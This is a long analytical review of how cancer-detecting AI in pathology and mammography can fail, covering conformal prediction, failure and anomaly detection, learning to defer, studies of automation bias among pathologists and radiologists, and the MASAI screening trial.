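Conformal prediction provides a mathematical guarantee about errors. It returns a set of possible answers for each slide, such as {normal}, {cancer} or {normal, cancer}, and the laboratory can send every slide with both answers to a pathologist.

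The laboratory first takes $n$ slides with known diagnoses that the developers did not use for training. For each slide, it measures how badly the correct answer fits the model's output, for instance as one minus the probability that the model gave to that answer. It sorts these values from smallest to largest and uses the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as its limit, where $\alpha$ is the error rate it will accept. With 999 slides and an $\alpha$ of 5%, the limit is the 950th value. The set for a new slide contains every answer that fits at least as well as the limit requires, and

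$$P(\text{true label in set}) \geq 1-\alpha$$

This holds if the new slide and the calibration slides are exchangeable, meaning that the 1,000 slides were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new slide's value is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the first 950. The argument does not depend on how the model works, which makes the method attractive for opaque detectors.

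But the guarantee is an average over all slides. If 1% of slides contain cancer, a method that returned {normal} every time would include the true label for 99% of slides, which meets a 95% guarantee, yet it would miss every cancer. The laboratory can prevent this by using only cancer slides to set the limit for the answer "cancer", so that the guarantee covers cancers as a group. Even then, the method could miss every case of a rare form that makes up 2% of cancers, because the guarantee allows errors on 5% of cancers.

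To guarantee a miss rate of at most 1% for each rare form of cancer separately, the laboratory needs at least 99 slides of that form. With fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the list, so every set has to include "cancer". The laboratory cannot give this guarantee for a form that nobody has thought to label.

The guarantee no longer applies when slides come from a new scanner or a different mix of patients, because exchangeability fails. A hospital can restore the guarantee by calibrating on its own slides, but calibration does not make the detector better at telling benign slides from atypical ones. At the Spanish hospital where Hernandez and colleagues tested their breast detectors, the two kinds of slide had almost the same scores. Many prediction sets would have had to include both labels, so the pathologist would have had to read most of those slides anyway.

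A simpler method is to choose a cut-off, count the errors among the labelled cases it keeps, and calculate an upper bound on the error rate. *ShiftGuard* does this for 315 acceptance rules, with target error rates of 5% and 10% and at most 1,000 labelled images. Trying many rules makes it more likely that one will look good by luck, so the bound has to be stricter. If a single rule kept all 1,000 images and made no errors, its 95% upper bound would be 0.3%, or 0.9% after the standard correction for 315 rules. Both bounds assume that new images resemble the labelled ones, and *ShiftGuard* reports no tests under distribution shift.

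### Comparing confidence scores

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to using a model's highest predicted probability as its confidence score. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues found that four research fields were working on failure detection, each with its own tests, so nobody had compared all the methods fairly. They tested the methods on six image collections, including small images of lymph node tissue from CAMELYON17, where one test used tissue from hospitals not used in training.

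They averaged the selective error rate over every possible cut-off, so lower figures are better. The table gives some of their results for the lymph node images. The first four rows come from a convolutional network and the last three from a vision transformer, a newer kind of network, which had learned from everyday photographs before the team trained it on these images.

| Confidence score | Familiar hospitals | Unfamiliar hospital |
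|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 1.0% | 14.3% |
| Highest probability, averaged over 50 runs | 0.7% | 15.1% |
| ConfidNet, a trained add-on | 0.5% | 13.2% |
| DeepGamblers, a score learned in training | 0.4% | 21.8% |
| Transformer: highest probability | 0.009% | 6.3% |
| Transformer: highest probability, averaged over 50 runs | 0.005% | 30.4% |
| Transformer: distance from the training data | 0.12% | 9.5% |

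(The 50 runs differ because each randomly switches off part of the network.)

Every score did much worse on tissue from the unfamiliar hospital. Part of this decline came from the classifier making more mistakes there, and these averages do not show how much came from the confidence scores ranking those mistakes badly. Both problems would affect a hospital. For each network, the score that did best at familiar hospitals was among the worst at the unfamiliar one, so a developer who relied on results from familiar tissue could have made a very poor choice.

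No method consistently beat using the model's highest class probability as its confidence score across the six image collections. ConfidNet did better on the lymph node images but more than twice as badly on wildlife photographs similar to its training images. Jaeger and colleagues also found that saving the transformer's outputs with less numerical precision made them worse at identifying errors. On lymph node tissue, the AUC for separating errors from correct answers fell from 0.96 to 0.89 because the lower precision rounded many high probabilities to exactly 1. A laboratory that wants to find confident errors therefore has to check how precisely its software stores the scores.

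These networks are older than today's pathology foundation models. The lymph node results varied so much that the team averaged ten training runs of the convolutional network. A laboratory will use a single cut-off, so the average over all cut-offs is only a rough guide for it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) uses the same benchmark to re-examine how to score such methods.

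*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) tested whether the error rate among the cases a system keeps falls as it passes on more of the doubtful ones. The test used a mixture of familiar images and images from classes absent from training. For most of the confidence scores, the error rate did not fall steadily, so in such a situation, giving the pathologist more slides to read may not make the unread ones any safer. Two newer scores and one based on distance to similar images avoided the problem, but the experiment did not involve tissue.

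### Recognising unfamiliar tissue

Out-of-distribution detection means checking whether an input differs from the training data. Jaeger and colleagues argue that researchers too often equate this with detecting errors. In their example, a classifier that tells apes from bears may correctly classify an ape of a breed it has never seen, and it may misclassify an ordinary bear. An unfamiliar input guarantees a wrong answer only when it shows neither animal, such as a picture of a house number.

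In medical images, a shift in the data also does not reliably indicate failure. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) tested networks that outline organs and tumours. The networks performed worse on average when the data shifted, but they still outlined some shifted cases well and failed on some familiar ones. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) therefore describes the stricter goal of accepting correct answers even on shifted images and rejecting wrong answers wherever they occur.

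This distinction matters for a detector at a new hospital. The foundation models that de Jong and colleagues tested produce numbers that can be used to identify which medical centre nearly every tile came from. A warning based on those numbers might flag every slide from a new laboratory as unfamiliar. That would be a good reason to test the detector before adopting it, but it would not help a pathologist decide which of today's slides to read.

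Recognising unfamiliar tissue is more useful when a disease was absent from the training data. A classifier has to choose among the categories it was given, and it can be confident even when none of them is right. Dippel and colleagues cite an experiment in which Dolezal and colleagues tested a model that distinguished two types of lung cancer. The model had a carefully designed uncertainty measure, but it still assigned 21.5% of slides with other cancers to one of its two types with high confidence.

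In *AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise the common findings in stomach and colon biopsies and treat anything else as an anomaly. They did this because collecting enough examples of every rare disease is impractical. The ten most common findings account for about 90% of cases, while the remaining 10% in their data included 56 diseases, many of them cancers.

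Their best method needed no examples of the rare diseases. The network learned to tell common stomach or colon tissue from tissue of other organs, such as prostate, kidney and liver, which stood in for the rare diseases. It then estimated the probability that each tile of a new slide was anomalous, and the slide's score was the average of the highest 10% of these probabilities. The team tested this on slides from the Charité hospital in Berlin, including 100 stomach and 100 colon slides with rare findings. The AUC was 0.95 for stomach and 0.91 for colon. On slides from a Munich hospital that used a different scanner, it was 0.945 for stomach and 0.86 for colon without retraining.

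The Munich result is encouraging because many other signals deteriorated at new hospitals. The test was somewhat easy, since the team left out slides with conspicuous tears unlike those in Berlin and chose colon slides with similar levels of inflammation. The team also found that standardising the colours and varying them during training was critical for the method to work elsewhere.

Cancers stood out most clearly, including lymphomas, sarcomas and melanoma that had spread to the gut. The network did not detect intestinal spirochaetosis, in which bacteria form a thin, fuzzy line on the surface of the colon, or pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discolouration. It also performed poorly on collagenous and lymphocytic colitis, the two main forms of microscopic colitis. IGUANA missed 21 slides of microscopic colitis at Coventry, so if a hospital added this kind of anomaly detector as a safeguard,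 both systems might miss the same disease.

Dippel and colleagues calculated how many slides with common findings a laboratory could set aside while still catching a given share of the rare ones:

| Share of rare findings caught | Stomach | Colon | Colon, leaving out spirochaetosis and pseudomelanosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36% | 4% | 22% |
| 99% | 52% | 5% | 49% |
| 95% | 73% | 38% | 85% |

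In *AI in medicine*, LMU Munich's announcement of the work, the pathologist Frederick Klauschen says AI could diagnose a quarter to a third of cases automatically. The stomach figure supports this, but the colon figure does only if one excludes the two conditions the network failed to recognise. It is reasonable to exclude the harmless discolouration but harder to justify excluding the infection, even though pathologists also usually need a special stain to see it.

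The team chose the threshold that caught every rare finding using the same slides on which it measured performance. Even if the threshold had come from other slides, a system that caught all 100 rare findings could still miss about 3% of them in a larger sample. A laboratory that received 10,000 stomach biopsies, 1,000 of them with rare findings, could set aside about 3,260 of the common ones, but up to 30 of the rare ones might also go unread.

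An anomaly detector may also fail to flag a slide on which Dr A's program has missed a small metastasis. The program learned to find breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes, so the slide may contain nothing unfamiliar.

### Looking inside the model

The highest probability condenses everything a network has calculated into one number, and some information about errors may be lost on the way. Several methods therefore use the network's internal numbers, or features. A common one measures how far a case lies from the training data:

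$$d(x) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

Here $h$ is the list of features for the new case, $\mu$ is the average list for a class in the training data, and $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary together. A case far from every class gets low confidence. This measure is the "distance from the training data" in the table of lymph node results, where it did worse than the highest probability at both familiar and unfamiliar hospitals.

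*Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) offers one possible reason. The study compared two kinds of image of the same prostate tissue. The researchers first scanned the tissue with an infrared microscope, which measures how strongly each point absorbs ten bands of infrared light and so reveals its chemical make-up. They then stained the same sections in the usual way and photographed them. They trained a standard network to find tumour in each kind of image and tested it on different patients.

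A network trained on infrared images was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 83.9% for one trained on real stained images. The infrared images contained enough information for software to turn them into convincing stained images, and a network trained on those artificial images was right 83.2% of the time. The network trained directly on the infrared images had relied mainly on the overall chemical signal and made little use of the shapes in the tissue. When the team averaged each infrared image into a single set of ten values, which removed every shape, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

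The infrared network was also worse at indicating its uncertainty. Its calibration error was 0.16, compared with 0.11 for the network that used stained images. Oh and colleagues tried 11 other measures of uncertainty, most of them based on features. For each, they discarded the most uncertain cases, from 1% to 90% of the total, and checked the calibration of the rest. The infrared network did worse with all 11. Oh and colleagues suspect that difficult cases differ from easy ones in subtle ways, such as the shape of the glands. A network that has not learned to represent those shapes will produce much the same features for difficult and easy cases.

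The experiment measured calibration, not how many errors a pathologist would have caught, and few laboratories use infrared images. But the explanation would apply to any detector. A distance calculated from features can reflect only the differences those features capture. If a detector misses a rare tumour because its features omit the one difference between that tumour and normal tissue, the tumour will also look familiar by that distance. Hernandez and colleagues likewise found that uncertainty did not single out their detectors' errors on atypical breast lesions.

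*Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, published in September 2026, gives more reason for optimism. "Feeling of error" is a psychological term for the unease people feel when they may have made a mistake. Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined MedSAM, a network that outlines tumours in scans. They counted an outline as a failure when its overlap with an expert's outline fell below a set level.

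The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a list of features as a longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. Each entry, or "concept", is meant to correspond to something recognisable. The longer list had 1,536 entries, with eight active for each image patch. Some concepts matched the tumour or a zone of the prostate, and two radiologists agreed with the labels they were shown. Others predicted failures well but had no meaning a person could name.

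The concepts were less active when the network failed. The tumour concept typically responded strongly on successful scans and weakly or not at all on failures. The team trained a classifier to predict failures from the concepts at six depths of the network, then tested it on 158 prostate MRI scans from a collection not used to develop either the network or the classifier.

Its AUC for separating failures from successes was 0.74. Four scores based on the network's output had AUCs of 0.48 to 0.53, no better than guessing. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that internal signals can still identify failures after a distribution shift when output confidence cannot. But the result is modest for a safety check. If another measure in the paper follows its usual definition, catching 95% of the failures would also mean flagging 64% of the successful scans.

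The comparison also favoured the internal signals because the classifier using them was trained on labelled failures, while the output scores were not. Training a similar classifier on the outputs alone would show how much of the advantage comes from looking inside the network. In the lymph node tests, training did not reliably improve an output-based score at a new hospital, but those tests used different networks and a different task.

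The paper's examples of detected failures are tumours marked where none existed and badly drawn outlines, but for cancer screening the more serious question is whether this method can find a tumour that the network missed entirely. A weak tumour concept may indicate a missed tumour, but it is also expected in healthy patients, who make up most of a screening programme. The method can correct some errors by deleting suspicious patches from an outline, but it cannot add a tumour that the network left out. Ma and colleagues also studied CT scans of the pancreas, but not microscope slides, and each type of cancer needed its own autoencoders.

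### Choosing who reads which slide

Sending a pathologist the slides on which the detector is least confident assumes that those are the slides where she improves on it most. Suppose a laboratory has 100 slides with tiny tumour deposits, on which the detector is right 70% of the time and the pathologist 72%. It also has 100 slides of crushed tissue, on which the detector is right 80% of the time and the pathologist 98%. She has time to read only 100 slides. If the detector's confidence matches its accuracy, the laboratory will send her the tiny deposits and avoid two errors, whereas sending her the crushed tissue would avoid 18.

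Learning to defer trains a system to decide whether to answer a case itself or leave it to an expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trained a classifier together with a "rejector" that makes this decision. Training uses past cases with both the correct answer and the expert's answer. A cancer that the classifier would confidently miss could therefore still reach the pathologist if the rejector has learned that she does better on that kind of slide.

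When a system can defer to several experts, it also has to choose among them. Normally, every expert must label every training case, which is expensive, and the best expert may end up with most of the work. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) address both problems in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*. They mention a radiologist who made a wrong diagnosis on a day when he read 162 cases, compared with an average of 50.

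Their system has a gating model, which gives each expert and the AI classifier a probability of being the right one to decide a case. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the system estimates the labels that are missing and who should have decided each case. In the second, it adjusts the gating model, the classifier and its models of the experts to fit those estimates. Between the steps, it corrects the allocation so that the average share of cases for each decision-maker $m$ stays within chosen limits:

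$$\varepsilon_{l,m} \leq \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(m) \leq \varepsilon_{u,m}$$

$N$ is the number of cases, and $q_i(m)$ is the probability that case $i$ goes to $m$. A department could use this to give each of three pathologists between 10% and 20% of the cases and leave the rest to the classifier.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the system on one collection with simulated experts and three with labels from real experts. The most relevant, Chaoyang, contains images of colon tissue that three pathologists labelled with accuracies of 87%, 91% and 99%. The team randomly deleted some of each pathologist's labels to test how well the system worked with missing labels. They also ran a version without the most accurate pathologist, presumably because a system can do well by sending that person nearly every image. Overall, their method matched or outperformed earlier ones.

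Staff also change, and a system trained to defer to particular pathologists may not suit their replacements. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) presents a method that aims to work with experts who were absent from training. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction instead of a trained deferral system to distribute cases among several experts.

A learned deferral system can still fail for the same reason as the detector. It learns to predict the detector's errors from past cases, and if those cases include no crushed high-grade cancers, it has no basis for sending one to a pathologist. A new scanner may affect it too.

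The tests are also weak evidence of how pathologists would perform with such a system. When the software deferred an image from Chaoyang, the researchers looked up the label the pathologist had given when the collection was made. She had not known that software would defer the image, and she had not spent the day reading only deferred images.

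## Studies of doctors and screening programmes using the systems

Hospitals that use a cancer detector usually have a doctor check its output and rely on the doctor to catch its mistakes. Tests of the detector alone cannot show whether this works. Saraf and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for their own prostate detector: they measured how well it read slides, but not how pathologists would use, accept or reject its marks in practice. Other researchers have studied doctors working with such software, and a few have also counted the cancers found later.

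### What an average gain can hide

In a clinical validation of Paige Prostate published in 2023, 16 pathologists read 610 slides with and without the software. With it, their average sensitivity rose from 88.7% to 96.6%, and their specificity from 97.3% to 98%. On 10,000 slides, 100 of them with cancer, these changes would reduce missed cancers from about 11 to three and false alarms from 267 to 198. The software alone would also miss about three cancers, but it would raise 515 false alarms, so the pathologists must have rejected many of these when using it.

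The software missed a cancer on so few slides that those slides barely affect these averages. *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, a liver cancer study from 2020, separates the cases the software got right from those it got wrong. On the hardest cases, pathologists were right 76% of the time without help. With help, they were right 94.7% of the time when the software was right and 31% of the time when it was wrong. On easier cases, they were right 91.7% of the time without help, 98.2% with help when the software was right, and 65.4% with help when it was wrong.

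If the software is right on a share $q$ of cases, the pathologists' accuracy with its help is

$$q\,a_{\text{right}} + (1-q)\,a_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ are their accuracies when it is right and wrong. On the hardest cases, this exceeds 76% only if $q$ is above (0.76 − 0.31)/(0.947 − 0.31), or about 71%. On the easier cases, the software has to be right about 80% of the time, because the pathologists have less to gain from good advice and still lose a lot from bad advice.

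The comparison probably exaggerates the harm. Cases that the software gets wrong tend to be difficult for people too, so the pathologists' unaided accuracy on those cases may have been well below 76%. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which outputs will be wrong.

### Experiments with planted errors

Automation bias is the tendency of people to follow a machine's output when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports the results of a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious it looks. They saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

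| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. A wrong rating may be only one step away from the right one, so this does not mean they would have missed half of the cancers. In addition, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept in a real product, and it is hard to know which way this affects the result. Radiologists who meet an error only once a month would be misled less often, but they might be less prepared for it.

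Experience protected readers more in an experiment on brain scans, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 cases, some of which had false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those cases as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% after seeing the false findings. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

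The aneurysm experiment tested false alarms, which are easier to catch than misses. A reader can look at the artery the software marked and decide it is normal. When software misses a tumour, there is no mark to check, and the reader has to find the tumour herself despite the software's negative result.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* provides some evidence on missed disease. Its participants read X-rays, then saw AI feedback and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong. The students still gained 4.4 points overall, but they became 3.4 points less accurate on X-rays that showed disease. A hospital that looked only at their overall accuracy would have concluded that the software helped them, although they were overlooking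 or misjudging more disease.

### Pathologists and real errors

Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the ones real software makes. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) therefore used a working detector and the errors it actually made. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first on their own and then, after a two-week break, with the detector's estimate in view. Laboratories need this percentage because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing, as the true percentage.

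The detector was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. The experts did better with it on average, but in 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert whose unaided estimate had been on the correct side of 25% moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction. The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, so the rate among wrong predictions must be higher. However, a person who estimates the same image twice may land on different sides of 25% even without assistance. The experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided, so it cannot show how many of the reversals would have happened without the detector.

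Rosbach and colleagues also modelled each final estimate $F$ as a weighted average of the expert's first estimate $I$ and the detector's advice $A$:

$$F = (1-w)\,I + w\,A$$

The advice had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate. If an expert first estimates 30%, correctly placing the sample above the threshold, and the detector gives 10%, equal weighting brings her final estimate to 20% and she rejects a usable sample. Giving advice equal weight is reasonable when it is as good as one's own judgement, but the experts could not reliably tell when it was worse.

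Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more years in the field relied less on the detector, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates.

A larger study of lung tissue had more favourable results. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists read the same cases with and without software, four weeks apart. Of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, 477 corrected a mistake the pathologist had made unaided, and 32 replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

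The software displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of these readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of them (77.5%). That percentage probably overstates automation bias. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had already been wrong without the software, probably because the same cases were difficult for both. In the other 12, the pathologist gave up a correct diagnosis. Pathologists had been right unaided in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so they gave up at least 30% of the correct diagnoses that the software contradicted.

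A hospital could warn pathologists about automation bias, which might help in some of the 12 cases but would not help in the 81. Those 81 need another source of information, such as an extra stain or a colleague with different experience.

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* tested whether a confidence score helps. Eight pathologists read 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without a model that displayed its confidence in each prediction. They missed the cancer in 35 of 312 readings of slides with carcinoma when they used the model, compared with about 54 without it. The model also missed the cancer in 19 of those 35 readings. In five of the 19, the pathologist had found the cancer unaided, so the model's advice may have caused a few of the misses.

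The model had low confidence in its predictions for all six cases in which it and a pathologist both missed the cancer. The less experienced pathologists followed these predictions anyway, and some called a carcinoma normal or only mildly abnormal. Specialists who got these cases wrong tended to choose a more serious diagnosis, which would do the patient less harm. The pathologists corrected all three slides on which the model mistook severe precancerous change for carcinoma, although it was highly confident about two of them. Three slides are very few, but the result fits the idea that people catch false alarms more easily than misses.

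### Articulate Pro

Participants in these experiments knew that no patient depended on their answers. Browning and colleagues studied pathologists at work in Articulate Pro, which covered 1,613 prostate biopsy cases at three English hospitals. The pathologists used Paige Prostate to help them report 1,049 of these cases.

In one phase, at two of the hospitals, the pathologist recorded a diagnosis before looking at the software's output. If the output disagreed in ways the protocol specified, she had to order an extra stain or consult a colleague before finalising the report. This procedure changed 21 of 386 cases (5.4%). Nineteen of the changes were to the grade of a cancer, and two were to a diagnosis of benign tissue.

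Local panels of specialists judged that five of the changes could have affected the patient's management. One man's grade went down, which made active surveillance an option, but he chose treatment. Another man's went up, which ruled surveillance out, and he had his prostate removed. A third became more likely to be offered treatment. The other two were the men whose diagnoses had changed, and both then had regular monitoring.

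The software was only partly responsible for these changes. In ten of the 19 changes of grade, the final grade differed from both the pathologist's first choice and the software's. In two of those, the software suggested a higher grade than the pathologist had given, and the second pathologist settled on a lower one. The software had prompted a useful second opinion, but its own grade was wrong. The protocol sent 142 of the 386 cases for such checks. Checking 142 cases chosen at random would probably have changed some grades too, but the study did not make this comparison.

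Knowing that they would use the software afterwards also affected how pathologists made the first diagnosis. In the case that changed from benign to cancer, the pathologist had seen the tiny suspicious area and was considering an extra stain, but waited, expecting the software to flag the area. Without the software, the pathologist would have ordered the stain, so this patient's cancer would probably have been found.

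By the end of the study, the pathologists trusted the software most when it flagged nothing. All eight who answered the final survey were confident that an unflagged case would usually turn out to be benign, or at most precancerous, and they ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the software's most useful function. But when they had made their own diagnoses first, its negative predictive value was only 76.7% at one hospital and 83.3% at the other.

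Most of the misses in those figures were atypical small acinar proliferation, which can require follow-up but is not a cancer diagnosis. This category has no clear criteria, pathologists often disagree about it, and the developers had not trained the software to recognise it separately. Only two of the 54 cases the software did not flag (about 4%) were definite cancers. That is much closer to what the pathologists believed, although with so few cases the true share could be as high as about 13%.

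In a later phase, pathologists could look at the software's output from the start, and its results appeared to improve. At the same two hospitals, its negative predictive value rose from 80% to 98% and its specificity from 66% to 87%. Browning and colleagues suggest that the earlier specificity was low largely because there were few benign cases. But if the two hospitals are combined, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in a thousand times.

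The reference standard may partly explain why the software scored better in the later phase. The standard was the final report, written by a pathologist who had seen the software's output, so a wrong output counted as correct if the pathologist accepted it. In the later phase, pathologists could see the output before forming their own opinion, and the protocol no longer required anyone to check disagreements. Pathologists may therefore have agreed with the software more often, which would have raised its score even if it was no more accurate.

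The overall shares of benign and malignant diagnoses were similar before and after the software was introduced, which makes a large shift in one direction unlikely. Some diagnoses could still have shifted from benign to malignant and others from malignant to benign. A cancer that both the software and the pathologist missed would not appear as an error in either phase.

Articulate Pro was also not randomised and did not track patients' outcomes. All of its pathologists were prostate specialists, so less specialised pathologists might gain more from the software or rely on it too much. One co-author worked for Paige, the software's developer, during the study, and another still did at publication. The company helped design the study and write the paper, but Browning and colleagues say it took no part in analysing the data.

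### Interval cancers

Researchers can judge software by which patients later turn out to have cancer, rather than by reports the software has influenced. Breast screening programmes do this by counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening examination and before the next one is due. A woman may, for instance, find a lump a year after a clear mammogram. Her diagnosis does not depend on how the software or the radiologist assessed the mammogram, so it can reveal a cancer that both missed. Counting these cases requires no knowledge of how the software works.

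Interval cancers are an imperfect count of the cancers that screening misses. Some grew only after the mammogram, and some missed cancers grow so slowly that the next screening finds them before they cause symptoms. A randomised trial deals with the first problem fairly well, because about the same number of new cancers should appear in both groups. Kristina Lång, who led the largest such trial, told Bloomberg that researchers use the interval cancer rate as a substitute for deaths from breast cancer, which take much longer to count (The Straits Times, *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*).

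### What the MASAI trial found

Lång's trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), took place within Sweden's national screening programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in The Lancet in January 2026. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, software scored each mammogram, and one radiologist read those with lower scores while two read those with the highest. The radiologists in this group saw the software's findings.

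The trial therefore tested radiologists and software together. If the software made the radiologists less careful, the extra cancers they missed should have appeared among the interval cancers, along with any that the software missed by itself.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

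The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had planned to call AI-supported screening non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The upper confidence limit was an increase of 18%, so the trial narrowly met this standard.

*MASAI RCT* (2026), an announcement from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, has "12% reduction in interval cancer rate" in its headline. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes the result more accurately. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the trial did not show that AI caused the difference.

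The numbers of cancers make this clearer. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11. If AI had no effect at all, chance would often produce a difference of that size, since the standard deviation of the difference is about $\sqrt{82+93}$, or 13. The same counts roughly reproduce the published confidence interval:

$$0.88 \times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{1/82\,+\,1/93}} \approx 0.65 \text{ to } 1.18$$

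The MASAI result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If AI does reduce them by 12%, a trial would need roughly 1.2 million women, 11 times as many as MASAI, to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

ScreenPoint Medical also advertises 27% fewer aggressive interval cancers. This figure comes from 43 cancers with AI and 59 without, and the same calculation gives a range from about half as many to 8% more. Gommers and colleagues present these figures only to describe what happened in the trial.

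Non-inferiority is less reassuring than it sounds, because the 20% limit applies to all interval cancers, including those nobody could have seen. If half of the interval cancers in the control group were invisible on the mammogram, an 18% increase in the total would mean a 36% increase in the cancers that radiologists could have caught. The true proportion is uncertain, but half is plausible. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Transpara, the software used in MASAI, correctly classifies about half of interval cancers.

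### More cancers found at screening

The increase in sensitivity is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, both screen-detected and interval, that were found at screening. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates in MASAI as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. With 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, the AI group's sensitivity is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. It would still have been 78% if the group's interval cancer rate had matched the control group's. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and only a small part from having fewer interval cancers.

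Radiologists with AI found about 74 more cancers at screening than the control group, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the following two years. Without AI, the other 63 or so would presumably have been found at a later screening, after the two years, or never. Finding a cancer one screening earlier may save a woman's life or spare her chemotherapy, but overdiagnosed cancers also raise the sensitivity.

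The European panel thinks that overdiagnosis is not the main explanation, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Another reason to doubt that explanation is that sensitivity rose for invasive cancer but not for cancer in situ, which includes the low-risk DCIS that doctors worry most about overdiagnosing. Neither fact is conclusive, since small invasive cancers can be overdiagnosed too. Later screening rounds will provide better evidence, because if AI mostly found cancers early, fewer should turn up in the AI group at the next screening.

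The benefit to radiologists is less uncertain. According to the European panel, the software reduced the number of readings by 44%. With no measurable increase in false alarms and no large increase in interval cancers, this reduction is a strong argument for using the software in a programme like Sweden's, even if it has no effect on interval cancers.

### Other prospective studies

In MASAI, the software influenced the radiologists directly. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If the software's score was above a set limit, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. This arrangement performed better than conventional reading. It also limits automation bias, because radiologists who don't know that the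 software has called a mammogram normal can't be less careful with it for that reason. However, it does not reduce the number of readings.

The European panel cites two large non-randomised studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. In one of them, false positives also fell by 32% and the reading workload by 34%. However, a screening programme that introduces AI may change in other ways at the same time, and for this reason *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, advises caution about before-and-after comparisons. It notes that only one randomised trial, with one AI system in one country, had shown an increase in cancer detection.

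Software can also help find cancers that a mammogram does not show clearly. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, researchers used AI to identify women who had a negative mammogram but a high predicted risk of breast cancer. Some of these women had an additional MRI scan, which gives information that the mammogram does not contain. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that their rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not have the scan.

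That comparison shows the value of MRI for women the software selected, but not how many cancers occurred among the women it classified as low-risk, or whether another way of selecting women for MRI would have worked as well.

### Does a good trial make opacity tolerable?

MASAI comes close to the evidence London wants when he argues that demonstrated reliability matters more than explanation. The researchers tested the software on the decision it would inform, with the people who would use it, and counted cancers that would come to light even if both had missed them. Nobody had to know what the software responded to. For an average woman in a similar programme, the trial is better evidence than any heatmap, and it would be unreasonable to refuse her the software because nobody can explain it.

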